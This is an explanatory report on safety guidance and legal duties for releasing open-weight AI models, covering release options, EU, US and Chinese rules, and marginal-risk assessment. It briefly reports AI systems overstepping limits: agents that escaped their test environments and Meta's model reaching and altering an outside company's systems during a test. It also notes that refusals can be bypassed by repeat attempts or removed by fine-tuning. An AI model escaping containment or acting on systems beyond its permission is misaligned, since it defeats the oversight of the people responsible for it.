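# Safety guidance for publishing open-weight AI models

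## Open-weight release and the guidance written for it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, alter it and share it. Meta in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI in China have released open-weight models. The leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic are closed, meaning that the companies keep the weights private and let customers use the models through a service.

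A developer who publishes weights cannot take them back. Since 2023, non-profits, governments, standards committees and developers have therefore written guidance, most of it voluntary, on how to estimate the danger, how to test the model, what protection to build in, what to document, and when to keep the weights private.

### What a developer publishes

A language model turns text into numbers, runs them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and outputs a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The weights are, roughly, the multipliers. They start as random values, and training on an enormous body of text changes them a little at a time to improve the predictions. Later rounds of training change them again so that the model follows instructions and declines harmful requests. The trained weights are saved as a set of files. The weights of Kimi K3, a large model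 from Moonshot AI, take up about 1.56 terabytes in 96 pieces, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

A model's weights are the numbers that encode both its knowledge and its tendency to refuse requests, and further training can change either. For this reason, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats the weights as the most important component for governance. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model (train it further on new data) at little cost.

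Many people call such models "open source", which overstates how open they are. In software, the term means that anyone can read, rebuild and redistribute the whole program. A fully open-source AI model would come with its training code and a description of its training data, so that outsiders could in principle recreate it. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, counted 16 notable open releases in a September 2026 report summarised by Tom's Hardware, and none provided the data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The European Open Source AI Index's *How open is DeepSeek?* rates DeepSeek as slightly more open than Meta's Llama and much less open than OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI.

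Outsiders need only a model's weights to repurpose it, but they need the data and code to check how the developer made it. Releasing the weights alone therefore carries most of the misuse risk of a full release but provides only part of the transparency.

### What the developer gives up

The most obvious thing a developer loses by releasing a model's weights is the ability to recall it. Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* notes that developers effectively cannot decommission systems that others build on released weights. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was found after release to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material. It was withdrawn, but copies still circulate. A developer that keeps a model closed, by contrast, can still release its weights later.

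Once the weights are out, the developer also cannot monitor how people use the model or trace a particular misuse to its source, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The operator of a service, by contrast, can log requests, notice a pattern of abuse and close the account behind it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the developer Z.AI.

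A closed service usually surrounds its model with separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. These filters run on the developer's servers, and *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business press, reports that DeepSeek's server-side guardrails are not released with its weights. A developer can publish a screening model alongside the main one, but anyone running the weights can switch it off. The main model is still trained to refuse some requests, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but testers got past the refusals with a few repeat attempts, without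 altering the model.

Finally, a developer that releases a model's weights loses the ability to force updates. When the host of a closed model fixes a flaw, every customer gets the fix at once. A fixed version of an open model helps only those who choose to install it, and by then many products built on the original may contain the flaw.

A developer who publishes weights gives up the controls that a closed developer keeps, but those controls are imperfect. Tse and colleagues concede that customers have used fine-tuning services to override the guardrails of hosted models, and that a closed provider sees only a narrow part of what happens downstream.

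### What others gain

Some research is impossible without access to a model's weights. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, need to read its parameters and the patterns of activity they produce, which a text-only service does not provide. AISI includes some of its own Model Transparency team's work in this category. Access to the weights also lets outside auditors check a developer's claims against the model's behaviour and rehearse attacks with the tools an attacker would use.

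The everyday benefit of open weights is local use. A hospital or a bank can run the model on its own premises without an internet connection, so no data leaves the building, and no provider can change or retire that copy. Developers can also adapt a model to a language or trade too small to interest a large company.

Open-weight models compete with closed ones on price. AISI calculated that one long simulated cyberattack, a run of 100 million tokens (fragments of text), cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with Z.AI's GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models with the most traffic in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to hundreds of models, had open weights. But closed providers had taken 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025, according to Linux Foundation figures cited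 by Tom's Hardware. There is less evidence of a wider economic benefit. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models specifically and had to infer a benefit from research on open-source software.

People disagree most about how much open models help with defence. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concludes that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both can be right about their own case, since Hugging Face has engineers who can put a large model to work overnight and most potential victims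 do not.

### The options between closed and open

A developer does not have to choose between secrecy and a public download. The usual options, from the most control to the least, are these:

- Internal use: only the developer's own staff, and perhaps a few outside testers, run the model.
- Managed access: others use the model through a service the developer runs, or as vetted users, and the developer can monitor and withdraw that use.
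- Staged release: the developer widens access step by step and makes a fresh decision at each step.
- Gated download: approved recipients get the weights themselves, under agreed terms.
- Open weights: anyone may download the weights.

In a staged release, a developer moves through the other options and may stop before releasing open weights. The names for these options vary between documents. Partnership on AI, for example, uses the terms "closed development", "restricted API and hosted access" and "open access", and adds "research release" for demonstrations that would need much more work before commercial use.

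### The main guidance documents

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, issued its guidance in 2023 as an interactive tool. A developer selects a type of model and a type of release and receives a list of baseline and recommended practices. In July 2024 Srikumar, Chang and Chmielinski added a companion for the organisation, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which covers both the original developer and the companies that adapt, host and build on an open model.

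In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published a report on models with widely available weights. It advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict publication for the time being. President Biden had ordered the report in Executive Order 14110, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appeared in July 2025. Özcan and colleagues describe it as a voluntary guideline that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. They note that for open-weight models it emphasizes safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

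In August 2025, AISI published *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a survey of technical measures. Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer that publishes weights, posted *A Safe Path to Open Weights* in July 2026. TC260, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's most influential AI standards body, released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September. Concordia AI and Z.AI published their framework in November, and DeepSeek posted a summary of its risk-management policy on its website on 3 December.

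| Document | Author | Date | Legal force | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment, with a companion on open models | Partnership on AI | 2023; companion July 2024 | Voluntary | All general models and release types; the companion covers everyone who handles an open model |
| Report on models with widely available weights | US NTIA | July 2024 | Advice to the US government | Risks and benefits of published weights; what the state should do |
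| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | European Union | July 2025 | Voluntary route to complying with a binding law | General-purpose models, open and closed |
| Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems | UK AI Security Institute | August 2025 | Advice | Training, safeguards, auditing and access for open-weight models |
| A Safe Path to Open Weights | Thinking Machines Lab | July 2026 | A company's own position | Publishing weights, including by gradual release |
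| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | TC260, China | September 2026 | Non-binding framework of a national standards body | AI risks in general, with advice for open-source developers and communities |
| Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework | Tse and colleagues for Concordia AI and Z.AI | November 2026 | Voluntary | Only open-weight models near or at the frontier |
| Summary of its policy on systemic AI risk | DeepSeek | December 2026 | A company's own policy | DeepSeek's models, as published weights and as a service |

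These documents do not form a common standard. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that one company could, after minimal evaluation, freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. Sixteen months later, after several more documents had appeared, Tse and colleagues still reported no consensus on what risk management open-weight models need, and no stated risk thresholds specific to them. The United States offers little further guidance. A voluntary White House framework for reviewing models for cyber risk reportedly left out open models, as The Next Web noted in August 2026.

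Practice lags further behind. The Bulgarian news article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies came with published safety test results. The figure is second-hand, and many of the 857 may be small models or variants for which nobody would expect a full assessment. Even allowing generously for that, the norm has been to release models without publishing safety test results.

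### How far open models trail closed ones

The frontier is the capability level of the world's best models at a given time, and so far closed models have usually set it. Analysts measure how far open models lag behind by finding when a closed model first matched the best open model's score and counting the months between the two releases.

Across general abilities, the best open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by about four months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index and found in May 2026 that the gap had averaged four months since January. The difference was 8 index points, similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla estimated a gap of 4.4 months, using data on how long a task models can complete. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind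 the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

AISI measured cyber skills, where a misused model can do direct harm. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested them in simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimates a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

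The other figures do not show the gap closing steadily. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a general lag of about three months in October 2025, slightly shorter than the four months of the following May. On cyber, Barry compared Z.AI's newer GLM-5.3 with the closed frontier for Epoch AI in October 2026 and found a lag of 6–7 months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The methods differ, so the numbers do not form one series, but together they suggest that the gap has fluctuated while staying within a few months.

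An open-weight model can also be only a short time behind the frontier and still be much less capable, because frontier models sometimes improve suddenly. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in joint tests by CAISI and AISI but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

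Not everyone who downloads the best open model can run it. Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3 needs 64 or more specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. These hardware requirements keep most private users from running the largest models, though probably not for long. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less.

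The gap matters because it gives developers and defenders time to prepare. While only closed models have a dangerous skill, their developers can watch for abuse, and defenders with access can find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with the same skill and no safeguards. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. A lag of four to seven months would have ended between August and November 2026. AISI says its measurement does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps, and its results cover only cyber skills.

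Models behind the frontier can also do harm. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet been delivered to users.

The width of the gap also determines how much developers should do under the guidance. Tse and colleagues scale their requirements by a model's distance from the closed frontier, with simplified evaluation for releases well below it, and DeepSeek sorts its models by a similar comparison. With a lag of only four months, the leading open models hardly qualify for simplified evaluation, though most open releases would have if the lag were several years. Their developers have to do the fuller assessment before publishing, because released weights cannot be recalled.

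## Legal duties that apply when weights are published

Much of the guidance on open weights is voluntary, but publishing a model can create legal duties, sometimes in countries where the developer has no office. The duties that apply depend on where people can obtain the model, how much computation went into training it, what its licence allows, how large the developer is, and whether the developer also runs the model as a public service. The European Union has the most detailed rules, so they are a good place for a developer to start.

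### When an upload falls under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has a chapter on general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks competently. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Engineers commonly estimate the figure for a language model by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of tokens it trained on, and then by six. A model with one billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens is almost exactly at the threshold, and models near the frontier are far above it.

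The duties fall on the "provider", the company or person that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats a first upload to a public repository, for download in the EU, as placing the model on the market. The provider is the developer who uploads the model, not the site that hosts the files. The law covers free distribution as well as sales, as long as the developer supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity. It applies to developers anywhere in the world.

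A developer can try to stay outside the Act by ruling out distribution and use of its model in the EU. Under the guidelines, if the developer has done this "in a clear and unequivocal way" and another company builds the model into a product, the company that brings the product to the EU becomes the model's provider. The guidelines leave open whether a licence term is enough when people in the EU can still download the files.

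The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer planning a release has good reason to follow them.

### What open-source models escape

The European Commission's online edition of the Act lists four duties under Article 53. A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

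Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties and do not need a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and provide a training summary because, as the European Commission explains, releasing a model under an open licence may reveal little about its training data. The exemption reduces paperwork but does not affect safety testing, which the Act requires only for models with systemic risk.

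Many open-weight models do not qualify for even this much. The licence has to let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the guidelines give examples of terms that disqualify it:

- a limit to research or non-commercial use;
- a ban on redistribution;
- a requirement for extra permission once a product passes a certain number of users;
- a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

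The guidelines still allow developers to include terms restricting uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and based on objective criteria. Developers may also check who is downloading, provided the checks do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. A developer that only verified users' identities before download could therefore keep the exemption, but would probably lose it by approving only selected users or barring users from passing the weights on.

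The developer also must not charge for the model. Under the guidelines, charging includes offering the model free to academics but for a fee to businesses, and making users buy support before they can get access. Collecting users' personal data in exchange for access generally counts too. Selling optional extras does not count, so a company can publish weights and also sell a premium version with more features.

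Finally, the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The usage information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what others need to integrate the model into their own systems. An exempt developer still has to write some documentation, though less than Article 53 would otherwise require.

### How a model loses the exemption

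A model loses the exemption if it is classed as a general-purpose model "with systemic risk". This class includes any model with high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes such capabilities once cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. By the estimate above, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just cross the threshold. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimate counts only those.

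The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. A developer usually knows the size of a training run in advance, so this duty can arise long before anyone decides whether to publish the weights.

The provider may argue in the notification that the model does not belong in the class, but it bears the burden of proof, and the full duties apply while the European Commission considers the case. A developer of open weights might argue that a model four months behind the closed frontier does not match the most advanced models. The Commission allows for this argument because it looks at benchmark results and expects the standard to rise over time, but it also considers how far the training computation exceeds the threshold. A provider whose argument succeeds must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

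Under the guidelines, existing or planned safeguards are not grounds for leaving a model out of the class, although they count later towards the duty to reduce risk. This rule is especially sensible for open weights, because users can remove many safeguards after downloading the model.

The Commission may also add a model below the threshold to the class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider can request a reassessment after at least six months if it gives new reasons. The power to designate models matters because computation is only a rough measure of capability, and developers keep finding ways to train strong models with less of it.

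### What the safety duties involve

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model fail or cause harm. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. These duties are the same for open and closed models. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission expects providers to address several kinds of large-scale harm: cyberattacks, manipulation of people, models that escape human control, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

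The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out a procedure for meeting these duties. Under its safety and security chapter, a company writes a framework that defines in advance which levels of risk it will accept. For each model, the company identifies and analyses the risks, applies safeguards, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable before going ahead. It reports the results to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. The chapter's measures against theft of a model's weights apply until the company publishes the weights.

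Monitoring after release is harder with open weights, because the developer has to rely on outside reports and on what it learns from hosts and users. The Code therefore puts more of the work before release.

Companies must meet the legal duties behind the Code whether or not they sign it. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. The European Commission warns that such a company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. If a company signs, the Commission focuses on whether it keeps to the Code, and may count its commitments in its favour when setting a fine. A company that signs only some chapters gets these advantages only for those chapters.

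### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

Anyone can fine-tune published weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who does so becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model.

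Very little fine-tuning comes close to using a third of the computation used to train the original model. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, that third is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on ten million tokens would take about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, or two millionths of that amount. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

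Someone who trains away a model's refusals uses almost no computation but may greatly change the model's systemic risk. This person is not a provider under the computation criterion but might be one under the broader test, and the Commission says that such cases need individual assessment.

The guidelines also justify the one-third threshold on the grounds that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This suggests that the provider can foresee the effects of small modifications, including the removal of refusals, and should cover them in its own risk assessment. The guidelines do not state this conclusion, but a developer of open weights would be unwise to assume the opposite.

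If the modifier does not know the original model's training computation and cannot estimate it, a fixed threshold replaces the ratio. The threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not. In the example above, the second figure is roughly a hundredth of the threshold that the ratio would give, so a developer who keeps the training computation secret could subject downstream developers to duties they would not otherwise have.

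A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties.

### Enforcement in the EU since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. That extra time covers many older open-weight models that people still download.

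The Commission can demand documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider add safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, giving misleading answers, and refusing access for an evaluation. The provider has a right to a hearing before the Commission imposes a fine, and the Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

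A recall order can do little about weights that people have already downloaded, so the Commission has the most influence over an open-weight model before publication. The duty to notify the Commission during development gives it a chance to use that influence.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions with companies as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers kept for cases where these are not enough. The Associated Press reported in KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the AI Office was due to gain 38 staff to monitor AI companies, including DeepSeek.

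The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the EU AI Act in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set concerned safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published training summaries and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The second set is relevant to developers of open-weight models because the open-source exemption does not remove the duty to publish a training summary. The Arabic news site Arab48 reported in October that Chinese companies were among the recipients, though the Commission did not name them and the requests did not imply any breach.

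On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies had answered the earlier requests and that the AI Office was analysing the replies. She mentioned formal investigations only as a possible next step, so enforcement has consisted mostly of questions so far.

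A separate rule affects image and video models. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban covers AI systems, meaning finished tools, and weights are only one component of a tool. It is therefore less clear how far the ban applies to a developer whose published image model is turned into a "nudification" app by others. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

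### Federal policy in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal law. The NTIA advised against restricting open weights, but its advice was based on evidence from mid-2024 and came from a programme that has ended. A developer cannot rely on it as a statement of current policy or of what current models can do.

NIST, the federal standards institute, addressed developers more directly in AI 800-1, its draft guidance on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models. It issued a second draft in January 2025. Such guidance is voluntary, even in final form, so a developer does not break the law by ignoring it. NIST's broader AI Risk Management Framework, which Özcan and colleagues note could apply to open-weight models, is also voluntary.

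The Trump administration has since set up a voluntary safety review for advanced models. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review "apparently excludes" open-weight models. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which feared that officials were about to restrict Chinese open models. The claim matches The Next Web's report from the same month, but little about the review is public, and the government has not published its full terms. A developer should ask the agencies involved before relying on the exclusion.

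MacCarthy thinks the exclusion is a mistake, and his best example comes from Meta. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached an outside company's systems and altered them. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should exempt the new version from the same testing. He is right, because a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, whether or not the developer later publishes the weights.

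MacCarthy is less convincing on safeguards. Critics argue that reviewing open models is pointless if users can strip out the protections afterwards. He replies that people can also remove protections from closed models by fine-tuning them, or through distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. But a company that hosts a closed model can watch for both and cut off the customer, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy. A better reply would be to test open models with their safeguards already removed, so that the review measures what people will be able to use.

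MacCarthy also wants to ban models that fail their review. He accepts that copies would survive but expects a ban to work through the companies that host weights and rent out computing power, such as Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. That would probably keep a dangerous model away from ordinary businesses. It would do less to stop a well-funded group with its own hardware or anyone outside American jurisdiction. MacCarthy says that reaching people outside American jurisdiction calls for cooperation with China.

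### Export controls

The US government can use existing export law to stop a model's release. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its closed models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the country. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

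A similar directive applied to a model before its open release would in effect forbid publication, because any foreigner with an internet connection could download the weights. Applied after publication, it would achieve little. Khawam therefore argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right chokepoints. An American developer of a very capable model should check whether it needs a licence before uploading the weights, because a mistake could not be reversed.

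According to MacCarthy, American officials had suggested controls on Chinese open models in response to claims that Chinese developers trained their models on the outputs of American ones. Such controls would mainly affect American companies that use the models, since the developers publish from outside the United States.

### State laws in the United States

American developers' binding duties come mainly from state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. They must publish a report on each new model before or when they deploy it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to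 the state, normally within 15 days.

The California law has no exemption for open weights. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, among other things, so offering weights for public download counts as deployment. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers of this size should also check Illinois law. In each state, they should look up the thresholds for computation and revenue, and whether the definition of deployment covers a download.

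A start-up with revenue below the thresholds could publish a model as capable as Meta's and avoid most of the California duties, although the weights would be just as dangerous.

### China

According to Tse and colleagues, TC260, the Chinese standards committee behind the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, recommends that developers of open-source models work more closely with open-source communities to strengthen rules on disclosing risks, define prohibited uses clearly, and settle who has which security obligations. The recommendations are not legally binding, but they show what Chinese authorities consider good practice.

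China's binding rules concern services. The 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services apply to both open and closed models. Article 2 limits them to services offered to the public in mainland China and excludes organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. Özcan and colleagues observe that the measures deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights rather than the dangers particular to advanced AI.

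On that wording, the Measures cover a company that runs a public chatbot on a model but appear not to cover one that only uploads the model's weights. This is a reading of the text, not an official ruling, so a developer in China should confirm it with the regulator. Many Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, do both. Their service has to comply, as does any other company's public service in China built on the downloaded model, but the Measures do not clearly require a safety assessment of the weights before publication.

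### The duties compared

| Jurisdiction | Duty | Trigger | Open-weight exemption | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose models | Technical documentation, information for downstream companies, copyright policy, training summary; EU representative for foreign providers | Placing a model on the EU market, including by upload; indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP | Free and open-source models escape the documentation duties and the representative, but not the copyright policy or training summary | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
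| EU: models with systemic risk | All of the above, plus notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption), or designation by the Commission | None | The same fines; the Commission may also request restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| EU: modified models | Provider duties, with documentation limited to the modification; safety duties if the original has systemic risk | A significant change; indicatively, more than a third of the original training computation | As for the two classes above | As above |
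| US: federal review | Voluntary safety review | Advanced models; full terms not public | Reportedly leaves out open-weight models | None stated |
| US: export controls | Licence before export | A directive from the Commerce Department, as with two Anthropic models in June 2026 | None once a directive covers the model | Penalties under export law |
| California | Report on each new model and incident reports; large developers also publish a risk framework | More than 10^26 FLOP; revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | None | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
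| New York, from January 2027 | Published safety protocols; incident reports within 72 hours | Large developers of frontier models | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| China: Interim Measures | Rules on content, intellectual property and users' rights | Offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China | None by name; a bare upload appears to fall outside | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws |
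| China: TC260 framework | Recommendations on risk disclosure, prohibited uses and security obligations | None; voluntary | Not applicable | None |

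## Estimating the added risk of a release

Before publishing a model, a developer has to estimate how much more harm people could do with the weights than they already could with existing models and other tools. Most guidance calls this marginal risk. A model that repeats virus facts available in any university library adds very little risk, even if the facts are alarming. A model that guides an amateur through the laboratory steps where amateurs usually fail could add a lot. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science by experts from many countries, reported a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of open weights this way.

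### The steps of the assessment

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security to open models. It covers deliberate misuse and has six steps:

1. Name the threat. The developer states what harm people could do with the model, how they would do it, who they are and what resources they have. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, because writing malware and finding flaws in software need separate analyses.
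2. Describe the existing risk. The developer finds out how common and how serious this harm already is without open models.
3. List the existing defences. These include technical measures, such as spam filters, and laws.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. The developer compares the model with web search, older software and closed models.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition. Defenders may be able to use the same model.
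6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve or how cheap they will become.

The fourth step depends on the two before it. A scam email from a language model still has to get past the filters that catch scam emails from people, so a developer who ignores the filters will overestimate the added risk. A developer can also overestimate it by assuming that the safeguards on closed models always work when comparing an open model with them.

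Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two threats, the first being automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had free tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it breaks. The team knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating this search with open models. Defenders could also run the same models on their own code, and the team judged the marginal risk to be low.

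The second threat was sexual images of real people made without their consent. Here too the harm was older than open models. People had long used Photoshop to make such images, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open image models let people fine-tune a model on a particular person, and others with no expertise could then use the result on a laptop or phone. There were documented victims. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be considerable and thought it was too late to stop the general models from spreading. They recommended acting against the fine-tuned models and the distribution of the images.

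The low rating for software flaws dates from February 2024 and needs checking again. GLM-5.3 has since turned Firefox fixes into working attacks. That task is related rather than identical, but the result shows how much open models have improved. The rating assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The team wrote these assumptions down, so a later assessor knows what to recheck.

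The sixth step also calls for giving a range with the best estimate. If a developer estimates that a release will cause three extra attacks a year, with a plausible range of one to eight, the release could still exceed a limit of five. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises testing with a larger sample when the range overlaps the limit. Tse and colleagues point out that the range will usually be wider for open weights, because the developer does not know how much of the safety training will remain after others train the model further.

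### What earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to review seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse. Only the study of child sexual abuse material completed all six steps.

Studies often left gaps in the comparison needed to estimate added risk. A study of biological weapons clearly described an untrained person trying to create a pandemic virus, but did not cover how that person might proceed without a model or what they could find online. A study of targeted scam emails did not examine how open models would help scammers get past the protections built into email services. A study of disinformation showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of running fake accounts and avoiding moderators, which is probably higher than the cost of writing.

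Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study can still be right about the danger. They argue only that these studies do not, on their own, demonstrate an added risk from open models. The gaps in the studies do not demonstrate that the risk is low either. Seven studies are also a small sample, and some were not designed to compare open models with alternatives. Some members of the team worked for organisations with an interest in open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but the team published reasons for its scores that readers can check.

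### Who might misuse the model

The same model can be useless to one attacker and decisive for another, so the first step has to specify the actor. Tse and colleagues distinguish four types:

- Ordinary users run the model as it is and rely on published tricks for getting past its refusals.
- Skilled developers have a single machine with suitable chips and use public tools to fine-tune or edit the model.
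- Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build it into larger automated systems.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, data, money and computing power comparable to those of a model developer.

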